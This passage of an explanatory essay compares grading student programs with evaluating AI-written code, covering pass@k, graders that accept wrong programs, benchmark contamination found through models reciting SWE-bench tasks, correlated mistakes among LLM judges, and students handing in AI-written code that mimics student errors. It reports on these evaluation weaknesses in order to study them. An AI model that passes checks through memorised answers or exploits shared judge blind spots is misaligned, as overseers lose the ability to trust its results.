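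Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose only failures. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, there are 45 ways to choose two attempts and 21 ways to choose two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Benchmarks average pass@*k* over all tasks. A simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ, gives 51% here and is too low on average.

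The calculation has to be done separately for each task, because a model's average success rate doesn't show how widely its results vary between tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small Llama model that succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

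A high pass@*k* is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. One of Chen and colleagues' models solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt and 77.5% with 100, but reaching the second figure requires using the benchmark's own tests to pick out a correct attempt. When the researchers instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the model solved 44.5%.

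### Why the same grader can mean less

Developers often use tests to choose among attempts, and those tests make mistakes. Suppose a grader passes every right program and 10% of wrong ones. If 60% of a student group's programs are right, then out of 100 programs it passes 60 right ones and 4 wrong ones, and 94% of the accepted programs are right. If only 5% of a model's attempts at a hard task are right, the grader passes 5 right programs and 9.5 wrong ones, so only 34% of the accepted programs are right. In general, if a share *p* of the programs is right and the grader passes a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are right is

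*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The model could keep trying until something passes, but this doesn't help as much as it may seem to. Each attempt still has a 5% chance of being right and a 9.5% chance of being wrong and passing anyway. If the developer submits the first program that passes, Iyengar's formula gives these results:

| Maximum attempts | At least one attempt is right | Some attempt passes | The submitted program is right |
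|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 79% | 27% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% | 34% |

With 100 attempts, the model almost certainly writes at least one correct program, but the developer still submits an incorrect one two-thirds of the time. More attempts can't raise the last column above 34%; that would take a better grader or a better model.

When tasks vary in difficulty, more attempts can make accepted code less reliable. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 60% success rate, and half are hard, with a 5% rate. After one attempt at each, 83% of the accepted programs are right. With unlimited attempts, some program eventually passes on every task, but only 64% of the accepted programs are right. The model solves more tasks in total, but the grader also accepts many more wrong programs.

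Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval's original tests to accept programs and the larger HumanEval+ suite to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. When the researchers counted the harm from wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. In the hard task above, for example, if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, an accepted program is worth 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32 on average, so submitting nothing would be better.

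The grader's error rate also changes with the developer. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, probably because strong models make subtler mistakes. This is consistent with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. If a strong model gets 90% of its programs right and the tests pass 31% of the rest, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model gets 10% right and the tests pass 1.5% of the rest, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

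A teacher who has measured how often a test suite misgrades student programs can't assume the same error rate for programs written by a model. A rate measured on one model also may not hold for the next.

False rejects matter less when it is easy to try again. If a grader fails a correct program, the model can write another, unless the grader rejects every correct solution to that task. When only one attempt is allowed, as in METR's study or an exam, a false reject is final. Iyengar measured the effect of such rejects using a language-model judge that scored patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one patch per issue, submitting only those that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there were no others to submit.

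### Having seen the exam

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. Even those who don't memorise the answers will do better than students who have never seen them.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark score. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

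OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three reproduced material they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for a task when given a fragment of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task and its fix when given only the task number.

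This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much their scores rose as a result, because OpenAI published a few of the clearest examples but not the number of tasks affected. A model can also reproduce a memorized fix only when prompted with the right details, yet solve the task without using what it memorized.

Recall isn't always cheating, even for a student. Experienced Django developers might also know about `edit_only`, and knowing a library's features is part of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. But the task is set before Django had this parameter, and the issue doesn't ask for it, so a developer working from the issue alone could write a good solution and fail. The test was unfair, and contamination helped the model pass it.

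One way to tell study from recall is to change the task. A student who has learned from last year's exam how to remove duplicates can also remove them from a list of names, but one who has memorised the answer can only repeat it. Similarly, knowing how Django checks passwords would help a model fix many bugs, while knowing the exact lines that fixed one bug helps only with that bug. Researchers could alter the task so that the remembered fix no longer works, and see whether the model adapts.

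Models can retain more than students can. No student could read the full history of 12 software projects before an exam, let alone quote from it. Teachers can write a new exam every year, but developers use the same benchmark for years while copies of its tasks and answers spread online. LiveCodeBench Pro addresses this by collecting problems during contests, before any solutions appear. This protection weakens as new models train on newer data, so the benchmark constantly needs new problems.

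Contamination matters much less to someone who only wants the patch. If a model has memorized the official fix for a bug and applies it correctly, the bug is fixed. It is a mistake, though, to expect the same success on private code that was not in its training data.

### One developer, many copies

A misunderstanding in one student's head affects that student's work. A model's misunderstanding can appear wherever people use the model.

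Suppose 100 companies each need the same function, and any developer, human or AI, has a 1% chance of misreading a requirement. On average, one company gets a faulty function. If 100 people write the functions independently, it is extremely unlikely that ten or more companies get a faulty one. But if all 100 companies use one model that interprets the requirement the same way every time, there is a 1% chance that they all get the same fault. Models vary from run to run, so the real risk is somewhere between these cases.

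Switching to another model may not help much. Iyengar found that 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench all failed on the same 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, though unfair tests probably explain some of these failures. On the mathematics problems, if Gemma-7B and Llama had failed independently, adding Gemma-7B's attempts to Llama's would have solved 5 percentage points more problems. The gain was 1.6 points, because the two models mostly failed on the same problems.

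Shared mistakes are especially harmful when one model grades another. Suppose three judges each accept 30% of wrong programs. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 2.7% of wrong programs. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will accept 30%, so the extra judges catch no more wrong programs and their agreement creates false confidence.

Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the answers fooled at least six judges. Replacing a single call with a majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. On a set of science questions, the same voting method accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call. More judges therefore help catch wrong answers only if most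 of them aren't fooled by the same ones.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't ensure that their mistakes are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that mistakes were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that both tended to make mistakes in the same places.

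A judge can share mistakes with the model it grades as well as with other judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marked wrong answers as right if they would have given the same answer themselves. They overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known correct answers.

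People share mistakes too, as the students in Edwards' data structures course did when they wrote their tests. But a teacher usually knows more than the students and doesn't make the same mistakes. When a company uses the same model to write code and check it, the checker doesn't have that advantage over the writer.

### When students hand in AI-written code

In this comparison, we have so far assumed that the student wrote the program. If an AI system wrote it, the mark still shows whether the program meets the specification but may show very little about the student.

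The calculation for accepted code also applies to student marks. Suppose 60% of a class understands a topic, and 90% of those students get full marks on an assignment, as do 20% of the others. A student with full marks then has an 87% chance of understanding the topic. Now suppose half of the students who don't understand it use AI, which gives them a 95% chance of full marks. The chance that a student with full marks understands the topic then falls to 70%. If everyone uses AI and gets full marks 95% of the time, the chance is 60%, the same as before anyone saw the mark.

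The assumption that AI can do the work is realistic for beginners' courses. The questions in Yeltekin's study are typical of introductory exams, and the models from Anthropic and OpenAI got all of them right. A perfect score on an unsupervised quiz of this kind therefore doesn't show whether a student understands Python or pasted the questions into a chatbot.

Mistakes in a program don't prove that a student wrote it either, and a teacher who relies on them could easily be fooled. When Yeltekin asked the same six models to answer as a student with a particular misconception would, they chose the matching wrong answer 85–97% of the time. For *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), experts compared real student errors with generated ones without knowing which was which, and found them functionally indistinguishable.

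Oral checks test whether a student understands the submitted code, which the code alone can't show. A teacher could ask the student who turned in submission A, which finds the second-largest distinct value, what the program would return for [3, 3, 1] without the step that removes duplicates. Someone who understands the program can work out that the answer is 3. Models answer this kind of question easily, but in conversation the student has to answer without help.

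There is some evidence that people who build software with AI can misunderstand the result. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), participants wrote programs with an AI assistant and then described what their programs did. One wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing", but the program let those users open PDF files. Participants' descriptions were more accurate when they used Aporia, an assistant that records design decisions, than when they used Claude Code. How well people understand AI-written code therefore depends partly on how they worked with the AI.

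This comparison of tools was small and had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how accurately an oral check would identify students who don't understand their code. People also misdescribe programs they wrote themselves, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that AI wrote the program. A student who used AI but then studied the code carefully may answer every question well, and would deserve the mark if it is meant to show understanding.

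Oral checks also take a lot of time, 50 hours for 300 students at ten minutes each. If several examiners share the work, they may apply different standards, as the graders at King's College London did. A course could save time by questioning a random sample of students, but examiners would then learn little about what any individual student outside the sample knows.

Supervised exams test all students at once, and Brigham Young University Hawaii relied on in-class tests long before language models. These exams matter more now that students can get help from AI. The young learners who had an AI code generator wrote better code with it but did no better than the others without it, so marks earned with it would have overstated what they could do alone.

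None of these studies compares the same university students' marks on AI-assisted assignments, oral checks and supervised exams. Such a comparison would show how well assignment marks still predict marks on the other two, and whether a short oral check could replace an exam.

A supervised exam also has to be short, so it can't show whether a student can plan and maintain a large program. And a student who does badly without AI may still be able to build good software with it. If a course is meant to teach that skill, students could use an AI assistant during the exam and get marks for finding and fixing a fault in the task that the assistant tends to miss.
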